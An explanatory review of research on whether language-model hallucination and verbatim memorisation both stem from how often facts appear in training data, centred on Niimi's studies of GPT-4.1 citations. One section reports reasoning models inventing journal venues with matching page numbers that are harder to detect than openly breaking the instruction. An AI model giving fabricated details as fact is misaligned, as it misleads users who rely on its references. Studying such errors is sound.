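# Uneven coverage of facts as a common cause of hallucination and memorisation in language models

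## What the claim says and what would count against it

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have two well-documented faults in how they handle facts. One is hallucination, which means producing statements that sound right but are false. The other is reproducing parts of their training text word for word, the most visible form of memorisation, which is the retention of specific training content. In *Hallucinate or Memorize?* (November 2025), Junichiro Niimi of Meijo University argued that both faults come from a single process, and that the outcome depends on how often the fact appeared in the training text.

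Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, distinguishes hallucinations that contradict a document in the prompt from those that conflict with the training data or with reality. Niimi's claim mainly concerns false factual statements that a model makes without a source text. A typical example is a wrong birthday for Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist who studies hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the date three times, adding "If you know" to the question. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

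Verbatim memorisation has a stricter test. Researchers give the model the start of a training passage and check whether it continues with the exact words that followed. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) counts a passage as memorised if the model, given the passage's first 32 tokens (words or fragments of words), generates the next 32 exactly.

### How training turns text into probabilities

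A model acquires most of its facts in pretraining. Developers feed it a very large body of text, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Training reduces the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual token. Using natural logarithms, −log *p* is 0.02 when *p* is 0.98 and 3.0 when *p* is 0.05.

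Minimising this average pulls the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text. A model is calibrated when the two agree. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where rain falls on about 30% of the many days for which a calibrated forecaster announces a 30% chance. They also give a reason to expect a weak form of calibration in a base model, which has finished pretraining but not had the later training that shapes its answers. Their reason is that if scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down would lower the loss, training has not yet reached a minimum.

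This objective makes no reference to truth. The model learns from millions of other sentences that a date follows "was born on", but it can't infer a particular person's birth date from those patterns. A calibrated model that lacks the date spreads its probability over the calendar, so sampling from it produces a well-formed date that is nearly always wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between grammar and spelling, which recur and yield few errors, and one-off details, which yield many even when the training text contains no falsehoods.

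A fact that recurs in the training data affects a model differently from a fact that appears once. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed pretraining on partly trained versions of the open model OLMo and added passages about invented entities, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They inserted some passages once and others ten times, at intervals of 100 training steps. Each encounter quickly raised the probability the model assigned to the invented fact. As training continued on other text, the share of that gain the model retained fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps.

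When a model encounters a fact again soon enough, the new gain adds to what remains of the last one. Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold", an interval between encounters so long that the model loses each gain before the next encounter, however long training lasts. They extrapolated the threshold from fitted curves and expect it to vary between kinds of fact. Still, it suggests that spacing matters as well as the exposure count, which is the number of times a fact appears in the training data in any wording.

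Most facts appear only a few times in the training data, and together these facts form the long tail. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) found that a model's accuracy on a question depends on how many pretraining documents bear on it. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, find no agreed definition of the long tail, but they explain why rare facts are hard to learn. A fact's expected contribution to parameter updates is proportional to its frequency, and updates from common material often overwrite what rare facts contributed.

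### A toy calculation

The following formula is an illustration and describes no actual model. Suppose a person's birthday appears *n* times in the training text, always correctly, and the model starts with no preference among 365 dates. Let *a* be the strength of that starting indifference, counted in imaginary observations spread evenly over the calendar. The probability of the right date is then

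P(right date) = (*n* + *a*/365) / (*n* + *a*)

With *a* = 20, this gives about 0.003 for a birthday that never appeared, 0.05 after one exposure, 0.50 after 20, 0.83 after 100 and 0.98 after 1,000. A model that samples from these probabilities invents a wrong date 19 times out of 20 at the low end and repeats the right one almost every time at the high end. The formula contains no separate rule for inventing and for reciting. (The value 20 is arbitrary. A larger *a* moves the halfway point up with it.)

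Some evidence supports the general shape. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes 360-million-parameter models trained on invented facts, with a controlled number of exposures to each. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose steeply up to about 300 exposures and levelled off around 1,000.

But the toy model overstates how well rare facts are learned. After one exposure, the right date is about 19 times as probable as any particular wrong one, so a model that always output its most probable date would be right from *n* = 1 onwards. Real models do worse, so something else must weaken or displace rare facts, whether forgetting, competition from similar facts or limited memory. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) shows that, in an idealised setting, limited memory is enough to produce confident falsehoods, even with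 perfect data.

The formula also covers only a single choice, but reciting a passage takes many correct choices in a row. At a probability of 0.98 per token, a sampled run of 32 tokens is entirely correct about half the time. At 0.5 per token, this happens about once in four billion attempts. Word-for-word recital could therefore begin much later than reliable knowledge of a fact, even if both followed the same curve.

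### Niimi's claim and the two literatures behind it

Niimi calls hallucination and memorisation "two sides of the same probabilistic process", with knowledge density determining which one occurs. Knowledge density is how thickly the training data cover a fact or subject. Researchers measure it by exposure count or a stand-in. Niimi used the citation counts of scientific papers as a stand-in and found that GPT-4.1 reproduced the references for heavily cited papers more accurately. On this account, the model assembles a plausible reference from familiar parts when density is low and returns the real one nearly verbatim when density is high.

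References are an unusual kind of fact because their wording hardly varies, so knowing one is nearly the same as knowing its text. For most facts, knowing the fact is different from knowing a text that states it. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes knowing that Paris is the capital of France from remembering one exact sentence that says so. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models that learned facts from one repeated statement scored 26 to 28 percentage points lower under strict grading than under lenient grading, and varied examples of the same fact made it easier to apply. A thousand paraphrases favour usable knowledge, while a thousand identical copies favour recital, even though the exposure count is the same. A shared-cause account of ordinary facts therefore has to track both recital and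 usable knowledge.

The common origin of hallucination and memorisation went largely unexamined because different people studied them for different reasons. Work on leaked training text grew out of security and privacy, where researchers worried that someone could extract personal data from a model. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) summarises the main finding of that work, which is that extraction rises with repetition, model size and the amount of context in the prompt. Work on invented facts was about the quality of answers. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, treats hallucination partly as a measurement problem, since a correct answer may come from memory, reasoning or an invention that happens to be right.

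Machine translation provides an early exception. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) measured how far a system's output on a sentence depended on having that sentence in its training set. They took the hundred most memorised sentences and a hundred random ones, and tried putting different common words in front of each. Of the memorised sentences, 51 produced a drastically different translation with at least one of these words, compared with 1 of the random sentences. When they measured memorisation by exact match instead, the counts were 8 and 4. In this study, hallucination and memorisation occur on the same sentences, whereas Niimi places them at opposite ends of a frequency scale.

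### Three versions of the claim

Niimi's wording allows at least three readings, and evidence for one can leave another untouched.

The *predictive* version is only that exposure predicts both outcomes. As exposure rises, errors should fall and recital should rise, with a crossover at some intermediate level. A correlation is enough to support this, but it shows little about causes. Age, for example, predicts both grey hair and hearing loss, but through quite different changes in the body.

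The *single-mechanism* version adds that one process inside the network produces both hallucination and memorisation. If so, repeating a fact more often in training should increase memorisation of that fact and reduce hallucination about it. But two separate mechanisms that each respond to exposure could produce the same result. A sharper test would hold exposure fixed and disable the parameters the model uses to recite a fact. If the single-mechanism version is right, the model should then be more likely to guess about that fact.

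On the *sole-cause* version, exposure is the whole explanation, so a model should recall two facts equally well if their exposure counts are equal, whatever the prompt, the size of the model or the other facts in the training data. Existing evidence already counts against this version, since model size and context both affect extraction. Niimi does not quite hold it either, allowing that context can substitute for repetition and describing "memory interference", in which the model mixes up the details of heavily cited papers with similar titles. It is still an open question how much of the variation is due to exposure.

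### Rare coverage and uneven coverage

Niimi attributes the two faults both to the density of knowledge and to "the uneven probability distribution of knowledge in the pretraining corpus". These are different properties, and the toy formula depends only on how rare each fact is. If every birthday in a corpus appears exactly once, coverage is perfectly even, and the formula gives 0.05 for everybody. If half the birthdays appear 1,000 times and half 10,000 times, coverage is very uneven, but the formula gives 0.98 and 0.998.

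The best-known metrics in this area also measure rarity. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found that hallucination rises roughly linearly with the monofact rate, the share of factual statements in a training sample whose fact appears exactly once.

Unevenness matters on its own only if facts affect one another, by competing for space in the model, by displacing one another in answers or by changing the course of training. Zucchet and colleagues found that it changes the course of training. They trained small models on invented biographies. The models first learned the general spread of birthplaces and employers, then stalled before learning anything about particular people. Making some people appear far more often than others shortened the stall but slowed later learning about the least frequent people. Surprisingly, when training was short or the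 population large, the uneven mix could leave the model with more knowledge in total. In a corpus of fixed size, unevenness and rarity tend to occur together, because extra copies of one fact leave less room for others, and it is easy to mistake the effects of one for those of the other.

### The separate-failures view

On the separate-failures view, hallucination and memorisation have different causes and need different remedies. The best evidence for this view is errors that low exposure does not explain. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, distinguish errors where the model's parameters lack the answer from errors where they hold it, and found the second kind common. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between "confabulation", which persists whatever the prompt or sampling settings,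 and "semantic illusion", an error on a known fact that can vanish when the question is reworded. Kalai and colleagues add miscounted letters, which they attribute to a poor model for the task, and falsehoods copied from the training text.

This work shows that hallucination has several sources, but it does not by itself rule out that some of them are shared with memorisation. Popular myths are evidence both for and against a shared cause. They appear often in the training data, and this repetition makes the error more likely, contrary to the expectation that common material is safe. Yet a model that repeats a myth is still following frequencies, as the shared-cause claim predicts. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models came to recall false facts they had generated themselves during reinforcement learning, equally strongly whether or not they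 had retracted them, so the same statements were both hallucinated and memorised.

The two views still part company on several observable points.

| Observation | Shared-cause claim | Version at stake | Separate-failures view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises across facts | Errors fall, recital rises, and the curves cross | Predictive | The curves need not be related |
| Experimenters change repetition alone | Both outcomes move, in opposite directions | Single-mechanism | One can move without the other |
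| Questions concern common facts | Few errors | Predictive | Frequent errors on facts the model holds |
| Training text is rare | Little recital | Predictive | Recital of some text after very few exposures |
| Exposure stays fixed while the prompt or model size changes | Neither outcome moves | Sole-cause | Either can move alone |

Some evidence already counts against the prediction about rare text. Prashanth and colleagues sorted the passages memorised by the Pythia models, an open family with public training data. Passages with at least six copies in the training data made up the majority at every model size. But passages with fewer than six copies and no simple repeating or counting pattern grew from 4.49% of the memorised total in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest. Many of these were legal or liturgical texts, whose exact wording may be rare even though close variants are common,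 which weakens the evidence against the prediction.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) suggests why a few exposures can be enough. In the same models, training on other text kept overwriting what the network had stored of the frequent passages, so those passages had to be repeated to stay memorised. The rare passages that stayed memorised lay, on average, in directions that the rest of training barely changed. The finding is tentative because the study sampled only 32 passages per group and simulated the updates from saved checkpoints. If it holds, the exposure a passage needs depends on how much the rest of the corpus interferes with it, so a count of exposures alone will overestimate memorisation for some passages and underestimate it for others.

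## Studies of invented citations

Academic references suit a test of Niimi's claim because anyone can check whether a paper exists and whether its authors, journal and page numbers are correct, though these details may differ between a preprint and the published version. In Niimi's first example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was asked for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that ranks customers by their past purchases. It cited a 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two co-authors that does not exist. Chitturi and Raghunathan are real researchers who have written together, the journal exists, and a real paper's title begins with the same words, "RFM and CLV". Niimi suspected that the model had merged several genuine references.

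### One hundred references from GPT-4.1

In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), Niimi asked GPT-4.1 to name five recent papers, without searching, on each of 20 computer science topics. The topics included diffusion models, vision transformers and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model consults outside documents before it answers. The model had to give each paper's author, year, title, journal, volume, number and pages in separate fields. The prompt let it leave a field blank if unsure but gave it no option to decline the whole request.

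Niimi then looked up each title on Google Scholar. A fully correct reference scored 2, one that cited a real paper but got some details wrong scored 1, and an invented one scored 0. Of the 100 references, 15 were fully correct, 68 were partly wrong and 17 were invented.

Nobody outside OpenAI can count how often a paper appears in GPT-4.1's training data, so Niimi used Google Scholar citation counts from October 2025 as a stand-in. The reasoning is that each citation usually adds another copy of the reference to the literature, and famous papers also appear in course notes, technical reports and online discussions.

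To measure accuracy more finely, Niimi compared each generated reference with the real one using an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The cosine similarity between the two lists is close to 1 when the references nearly match. Among papers that exist, this similarity correlated strongly with the logarithm of the citation count (r = 0.75), which accounted for 56% of its variance. On a logarithmic scale, an increase from 50 to 100 citations goes with the same expected gain in similarity as an increase from 5,000 to 10,000.

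This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 describes well-known papers more accurately. It is weaker evidence about how hallucination and memorisation are related, because Niimi uses a single outcome measure and counts high similarity as memorisation and low similarity as hallucination. The two must therefore move in opposite directions, whatever produces them. GPT-4.1 also only filled in separate fields, whereas stricter tests of verbatim memorisation look for a model continuing a training passage word for word. "Verbatim" here means only that the contents of the fields are right.

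### The two thresholds

Niimi names two citation counts at which the model's behaviour changes, about 90 and 1,248. The lower one comes from a fitted curve. Niimi rescaled the similarities so that the worst match among the real papers became 0 and the best became 1, then fitted an S-shaped (logistic) function of the citation count *c*:

rescaled similarity = 1 / (1 + exp(2.360 − 0.523 ln *c*))

The curve reaches 0.5 where ln *c* = 2.360/0.523 = 4.51, or about 90 citations. Niimi takes this as the point where the model begins to move from assembling references to recalling them. The 2025 preprint rounded 4.51 up to 5 and gave roughly 100 citations, although *e*^5 is about 148.

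The midpoint of the logistic curve doesn't show that anything in particular changes at that citation count, because every logistic curve has a midpoint. The value 0.5 lies halfway between the worst and best matches in this sample, so dropping the worst reference would shift the midpoint. It does not mark the count at which half the references are correct. The curve is also gradual, passing 0.1 at between one and two citations and not reaching 0.9 until about 6,000.

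Niimi chose the upper threshold from the plotted similarities rather than from the curve, which is only at 0.80 there. The similarities cluster near 1 when the logarithm of citations is around 7, and the threshold is the lowest citation count in that cluster, 1,248. The paper with that count is about deep learning for tabular data and has a similarity of 0.996. Niimi says the model reproduces references nearly word for word above this threshold.

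But the lowest count among the successes reveals nothing about failures at higher counts, and Niimi's own examples include four.

| Real paper | Citations | Similarity | Wrong in GPT-4.1's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative adversarial networks (2020) | 19,612 | 0.914 | Title, year, volume, issue, pages |
| Retrieval-augmented generation (2020) | 12,218 | 0.816 | Last author, year, venue, volume, pages |
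| Switch transformers (2022) | 3,143 | 0.864 | Authors, year, journal, volume, pages |
| Self-supervised learning (2021) | 2,613 | 0.829 | Authors, year, journal, volume, pages |

The scores suggest that such failures were common. Niimi split the 100 references at the median of 818 citations and found a mean score of 1.245 in the more-cited group and 0.725 in the less-cited group. These means fit groups of 49 and 51 references with totals of 61 and 37 points, which also reproduce the published t statistic of 5.12. For 49 references to earn 61 points, at least 12 must have been fully correct, and the whole sample contained only 15. So at most 31% of the more-cited references were right in every detail, which is far from routine word-for-word recall. Some of the 49 had fewer than 1,248 citations, so this does not test the upper threshold directly.

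A reference can have a nearly perfect similarity score and still contain several errors, because embedding models are poor at numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested whether 13 embedding models could tell numerical details apart. They averaged 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5, and did no better than guessing on four-digit integers, the form in which years appear. The paper's footnotes link to all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the embedding model that Niimi used. In the first row of the table, a reference whose title and numbers are all wrong still has a similarity of 0.914. Niimi's correlation therefore mostly reflects the wording of titles, names and journals, and is weak evidence of whether GPT-4.1 had memorised the numbers.

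### From two states to graded recall

In the 2025 preprint, Niimi treated a piece of knowledge as either generated or memorised, with a threshold between the two. In the extended 2026 version, Niimi instead treated memorisation as a matter of degree, both between references and between the fields of a single reference.

Niimi's evidence comes from the 68 partly wrong references, each checked on seven fields. The number of correct fields rose with the cited paper's citation count (Spearman's rank correlation 0.667). Titles (r = 0.602) and first authors (0.504) began improving at fairly low citation counts, while co-authors (0.567) and journal names (0.373) stayed near zero accuracy until about 1,000 citations. Volumes (0.252) and page numbers (0.305) remained unreliable even for highly cited papers, and the accuracy of the year showed no relation to citations (0.038).

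Niimi explains the order by how often each field of a reference appears in the training data. Titles and first authors appear in ordinary prose and on web pages, while volumes and page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists. This improves on the original claim because a single mechanism can now explain why one reference combines a recalled title with invented page numbers. In the toy formula for birthdays, this means giving each field its own *n*.

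The year fits this explanation badly. Author-date citations always put the year next to the first author's surname, so it should be among the most repeated fields. Niimi proposes that the model instead draws a plausible year from the period when the topic was most active, and that only a few landmark papers appear often enough to override this. A simpler explanation is that the prompt influenced the dates, since it asked for recent papers and included a sample entry dated 2023. GPT-4.1 dated all four papers in the table above to 2023, although they came out between 2020 and 2022. If the model copied the sample year or followed the word "recent", the year's accuracy would be unrelated to citation counts regardless of what the model had memorised. Four examples can't settle this, but Niimi could check it across all 68 references.

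Analysing only partly wrong references also introduces a bias, because it leaves out the 15 fully correct ones. At least 12 of these were in the more-cited group, and all had the right year. Every remaining heavily cited reference therefore contains at least one error, which lowers the correlation for whichever fields are still wrong at high citation counts.

In other results, the year does not stand out as hard to recall. In 2025, Niimi listed it with the title and first author among the details that GPT-4.1 tended to reproduce exactly. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) found that years were about as accurate as titles, at 27–41%, while venues were less accurate and authors least accurate. That order held for every model and every number of requested references. The figure for years does not agree with Niimi's 2026 account. The low figure for authors may agree with Niimi's result for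 co-authors, if it covers the whole author list.

### The conflated Goodfellow reference

Greater exposure might not prevent the error in the table's first reference. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" at a conference in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in a journal in 2020. Several surveys of the subject have similar titles. GPT-4.1 combined Goodfellow's list of authors and the 2020 journal with the subtitle "A Review and New Perspectives", which belongs to neither paper. This is an example of what Niimi calls memory interference. Niimi judged whether a reference existed mainly by its title, so this one could also have counted as invented, which would have excluded it from the similarity analysis.

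The 2026 version compares such errors to those of a Hopfield network, an early mathematical model of memory. The network stores patterns as low points in an energy landscape. Given a partial or damaged pattern, it restores the original by moving downhill to the nearest low point. If two stored patterns are very similar, their low points can merge into a new one, called a spurious attractor, that matches neither pattern.

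Niimi links this to language models through a result by Ramsauer and colleagues. They showed that attention, which these models use to combine information from different parts of a text, has the same mathematical form as an update step in a modern Hopfield network. The step compares the input with each pattern, converts the match scores into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the patterns. With match scores of 10 and 5, the weights are 0.993 and 0.007, so the output is almost a copy of the better match. With scores of 10 and 9.5, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38, so the output is a blend of the two patterns.

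Niimi presents this as a conceptual analogy, not as proof of a mechanism. One difficulty is that attention compares parts of the text in the model's context, whereas a reference learned in training is stored in the parameters. The analogy also adds similarity to exposure as a cause of error, because blending in the calculation above depends on how alike the patterns are, not on how often the network was exposed to them. Controlled experiments on conflation can vary similarity and exposure separately, which is not possible with a sample of generated references.

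Another passage in the 2026 version is closer to the separate-failures view. It describes references above the upper threshold as discrete units that the model retrieves, in contrast to knowledge spread across probabilities, which would mean there are two kinds of storage. Nothing in GPT-4.1's output distinguishes a retrieved unit from a very probable sequence of words, so the experiment doesn't support this part of the interpretation.

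### What citation counts can show

Niimi's comparison of the more-cited and less-cited groups includes all 100 references, even though 17 of them are invented and have no citation count. Niimi does not report what value these 17 were given. The group means imply that at least 14 of them were in the less-cited group, and all 17 must have been if they were given the same value, such as zero. In that case, 12 of the 49 more-cited references were fully correct, compared with 3 of the 34 real papers in the less-cited group.

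On this reconstruction, much of the reported difference comes from invented papers. Among real papers alone, the mean scores are 1.24 and 1.09, and the standardised difference between the groups (Cohen's d) falls from 1.02 to about 0.4. Giving non-existent papers zero citations puts those references in the less-cited group because they are wrong, so the comparison can't show that low exposure made them wrong, even though such papers also appear zero times in the training data.

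The correlation of 0.75 has the opposite problem, because it leaves the inventions out. It describes how accurately GPT-4.1 reports a paper once it has named a real one, and has no bearing on how often the model invents. (It also uses 81 references, although 15 fully correct and 68 partly wrong ones make 83.)

Another complication is that GPT-4.1 chose the papers, and such a choice can be narrow. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025), Algaba, Holst and colleagues asked an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to suggest references for 10,000 published papers. It suggested 274,951, of which between 40% and 50% matched a real publication. About 90% of the matches were among the 10% most cited for their field and year, and over 60% were among the top 1%, more than twice the share in the human-written reference lists. A model left to choose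 rarely names an obscure real paper, and the few it does name may be untypical, for instance because they are short, have distinctive titles or circulate widely outside journals.

This preference for famous papers is evidence for the predictive version of the claim, since exposure appears to determine which papers a model names at all. It also means that Niimi's data can't show how likely GPT-4.1 is to get a given little-cited paper right. The word "recent" in Niimi's prompt adds to the difficulty, because it directed the model to the period in which it was most likely to invent citations. According to *GhostCite* (2026), the share of generated citations that were invented rose with the publication year they carried, from 27.61% for 2000 to 98.75% for 2025. This trend is compatible with an exposure effect, since recent papers have had less time to gather citations.

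Niimi also collected the citation counts in October 2025, 16 months after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff of June 2024. A paper in a fast-growing area such as RAG may have gained many of its citations in between, so its count may overstate its exposure during training. This could explain the error on the RAG paper, which had 12,218 citations. It could also explain why references on RAG and LoRA, a method for adapting models with less compute, scored poorly even though both topics are now very popular. It is a less plausible explanation for generative adversarial networks, which were famous long before 2024.

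A better design is to choose the papers in advance. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) selected 931 papers in four fields, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of each, and asked for the full reference. The models got 92.7% of the details right for highly cited papers, 82.0% for little-cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, most of which were too new to be in the training data. The year was among the most accurate details, at 98.7% for highly cited papers and 88.3% for little-cited ones.

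The models could search the web in this study, however, and did so for 97.4% of the papers. Famous papers are easier to find online as well as easier to remember, so search probably explains part of the decline. GPT-5's accuracy on artificial intelligence papers fell from 59.7% for 2025 to 34.6% for 2026, even though its knowledge ends in October 2024 and it should remember neither group. The closest thing to a test of memory comes from 49 references for which GPT-5 did not search. It got 85.1% of their details right, but 48 of them were to highly cited papers, so the result can't be compared with its memory of little-cited ones.

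Rao and Callison-Burch also give a reason not to apply one field's citation threshold to another. In their study, the highly cited papers had a median of 3,567 citations in medicine and 500 in quantum computing. Yet across all papers, the models were less accurate in medicine (77.7%) than in quantum computing (86.8%). Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the gap largely to inconsistent volume, issue and page data in medical databases, which a citation count does not measure.

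Niimi acknowledges several of these limits, including the single model, the small sample that manual checking allowed, the restriction to English-language computer science and the single date for citation counts. Niimi also notes that the effects were large and statistically significant despite the small sample, and that a later study found inventions in two other models over 1,000 references. The size and significance of the effects make it unlikely that the correlation arose by chance. They do not resolve the problems with the choice of papers, the treatment of inventions or the insensitivity to digits, since a larger sample collected in the same way would have the same biases. The later study confirms that other models invent references, but it does not estimate thresholds for them.

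### The same models with more reasoning

Niimi's later study examines the effect of reasoning, another of the acknowledged gaps. Many recent models can generate intermediate text before the final answer, and users can set how much they generate. This setting does not change the model's parameters or training data, so any change in errors counts against the claim that uneven coverage is the only cause.

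Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 computer-science topics. The restriction to journals was meant to make the task difficult, because researchers in these areas publish mainly at conferences. The prompt required the models to fill in every field of each reference. Niimi ran each model with reasoning off or minimal and again with reasoning set to medium or high, collecting 250 references per condition. Twenty students checked the references on Google Scholar, and Niimi reviewed their verdicts.

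| Outcome | GPT-5.2, none | GPT-5.2, medium | Gemini, minimal | Gemini, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, but not a journal article | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper with a false journal | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Invention | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| None of these errors | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other three. For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, Niimi's table gives 8.8% inventions, but its count of 20 in 250 is 8.0%. The rise in false journals was statistically significant for both Gemini and GPT-5.2, but the rise in inventions was significant only for Gemini.

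Niimi emphasises a trade-off in which reasoning replaces honest violations of the instruction with falsehoods that are harder to detect. For example, the forecasting method Autoformer was presented at the NeurIPS conference, but a model with reasoning on placed it in a journal of the engineering society IEEE and supplied matching volume, issue and page numbers. The trade-off is real, but the last row shows a larger change. With reasoning, both models found many more references that met the instruction without a false journal. Reasoning also raised the share of references with fully accurate details, whatever the type of publication, from 56.0% to 66.4% for GPT-5.2, but lowered it from 63.2% to 49.2% for Gemini.

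The false journals matter most for the shared-cause claim. Niimi describes them as different in kind from the inventions that fill gaps in sparse knowledge, because the model distorts something it knows. This is a substantial concession, since Niimi also makes the shared-cause claim. But the support for it is incomplete, because Niimi infers from the Autoformer paper's high citation count that the model knew its true venue, which assumes the earlier threshold instead of testing it. Asking the same model where Autoformer appeared, without requiring a journal, would give direct evidence.

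The single-mechanism version could also accommodate the distortions. A language model's probabilities depend on everything in the prompt, and a request for journal articles makes every journal name more probable, including the wrong ones. On this account, a conference that is the true venue has a high probability when the question is neutral, but a plausible journal becomes more probable when the prompt rules conferences out. Both answers come from one set of learned probabilities, but the outcome then depends on the wording of the request as well as on exposure.

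Reasoning helped more clearly in a larger study without such a trap. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, took 1,000 papers from the collection that Algaba and colleagues had built for GPT-4o. They gave GPT-5.5, without search tools, the title, authors, year, venue and abstract of each paper and asked for 20 relevant references, once at low and once at high reasoning effort. A program looked for each of the 39,986 references in four bibliographic databases and counted it as verified if the title and authors matched closely and the first author's surname matched exactly.

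High effort raised the verified share of references from 78.3% to 84.8%. The average gain per paper was 6.53 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.78 to 7.28), and there were gains in every field of research that the study reported separately. The share of references with no acceptable match fell from 12.40% to 6.76%, though some unmatched references may be real, since the databases have gaps. The share whose details agreed with the databases rose from 61.5% to 71.7%, but this check tolerated small differences in titles and ignored volumes and page numbers.

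Mobini and colleagues also scored GPT-5.5's summaries of its reasoning and found more signs of caution and of checking details at high effort. Within each effort level, however, papers whose summaries had more signs of checking did not consistently have more verified references, so the summaries don't show what produced the improvement.

These results rule out the claim that uneven coverage is the only cause of invented references, because GPT-5.5's errors differed between the two settings even though its training data were the same. Whether the other versions of the claim hold depends on how the improvement came about, which could have happened in at least two ways.

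One possible explanation is that the model chose different papers at high effort. Only 7,334 references appeared in both the low-effort and high-effort lists, a little over a third of each. Mobini and colleagues warn that high effort may have shifted the choice towards more cited or better indexed publications. If so, exposure could still predict accuracy for each paper exactly as before, and the model would have chosen more papers that it was likely to cite accurately.

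The other possibility is that the model made better use of the same knowledge. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.3, which the toy formula gives after eight or nine exposures, and the rest is spread across many wrong answers. A single sample is then right 30% of the time. If the model generated ten candidates and kept the most frequent one, it would be right about 85% of the time, because the right answer is the one that tends to recur. *GhostCite* reports this pattern for real references, with valid citations much more stable across repeated runs than invented ones (mean stability of up to 0.58 against up to 0.23). It is unknown whether GPT-5.5 does anything equivalent within its reasoning.

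In the second case, exposure would determine how strongly the model favours the right answer, and how the model turns its probabilities into an answer would determine how often it errs. The single-mechanism version is compatible with this, but a fixed citation threshold isn't, because the threshold would move with the reasoning setting. Comparing the accuracy of the 7,334 shared references between effort settings could separate the two explanations. If their details were more accurate at high effort, the model must have recalled the same papers better, whereas if only the rest of the list improved, the gain came from the choice of papers.

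## Studies that compare training text with model answers

Some developers, unlike OpenAI, publish their models' training text. Researchers can count how often a fact or passage appears in that text and then test the model on it. The models in these studies are smaller than the leading commercial models, and most are older.

### Documents that contain the answer

Kandpal and colleagues used a program to identify the people, places and things named in 2.1 terabytes of training data and in two standard sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For a question about the city where the poet Dante was born, they counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence.

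BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. The number of documents that mentioned only the subject (such as Dante) or only the answer (such as Florence) also predicted accuracy across the whole set. Neither number predicted accuracy among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. Accuracy therefore seems to depend more on how often the two names appear together than on how well known either one is.

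The count of relevant documents is rough, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying where Dante was born. Kandpal and colleagues read one relevant document for each of 300 questions, and only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. A count of 10,000 may therefore include about 3,300 documents that state the fact.

The number of people who look a subject up is a measure that is easier to collect. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used monthly Wikipedia page views and introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions of 16 kinds, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of page views for almost every kind of question, with correlations of up to roughly 0.4. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo 6B got 15% right and a much larger GPT-3 model got 19%, so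 the extra size barely helped. Kandpal and colleagues did find that accuracy on rare questions rose steadily with model size, but on their trend line a model would need over 10^18 parameters to match people.

Newer studies mostly confirm the link and measure exposure better. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) studied nanochat, a family of small models trained on 97 million educational web pages. The researchers searched those pages for each answer and used another language model to check that the page actually answered the question. Models of about 2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on questions with more than 50 supporting pages as on those with 1 to 5. One of these models correctly answered 11% to 20% of the supported questions, depending on the question set, but only about 1% of the questions for which the search found no support. The smallest models, with 561 million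 parameters, did not show this doubling and got almost nothing right, so exposure had little effect in models that lacked capacity.

The link also holds across languages. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined successive versions of the open model OLMo and found that the link appeared early in training and then strengthened.

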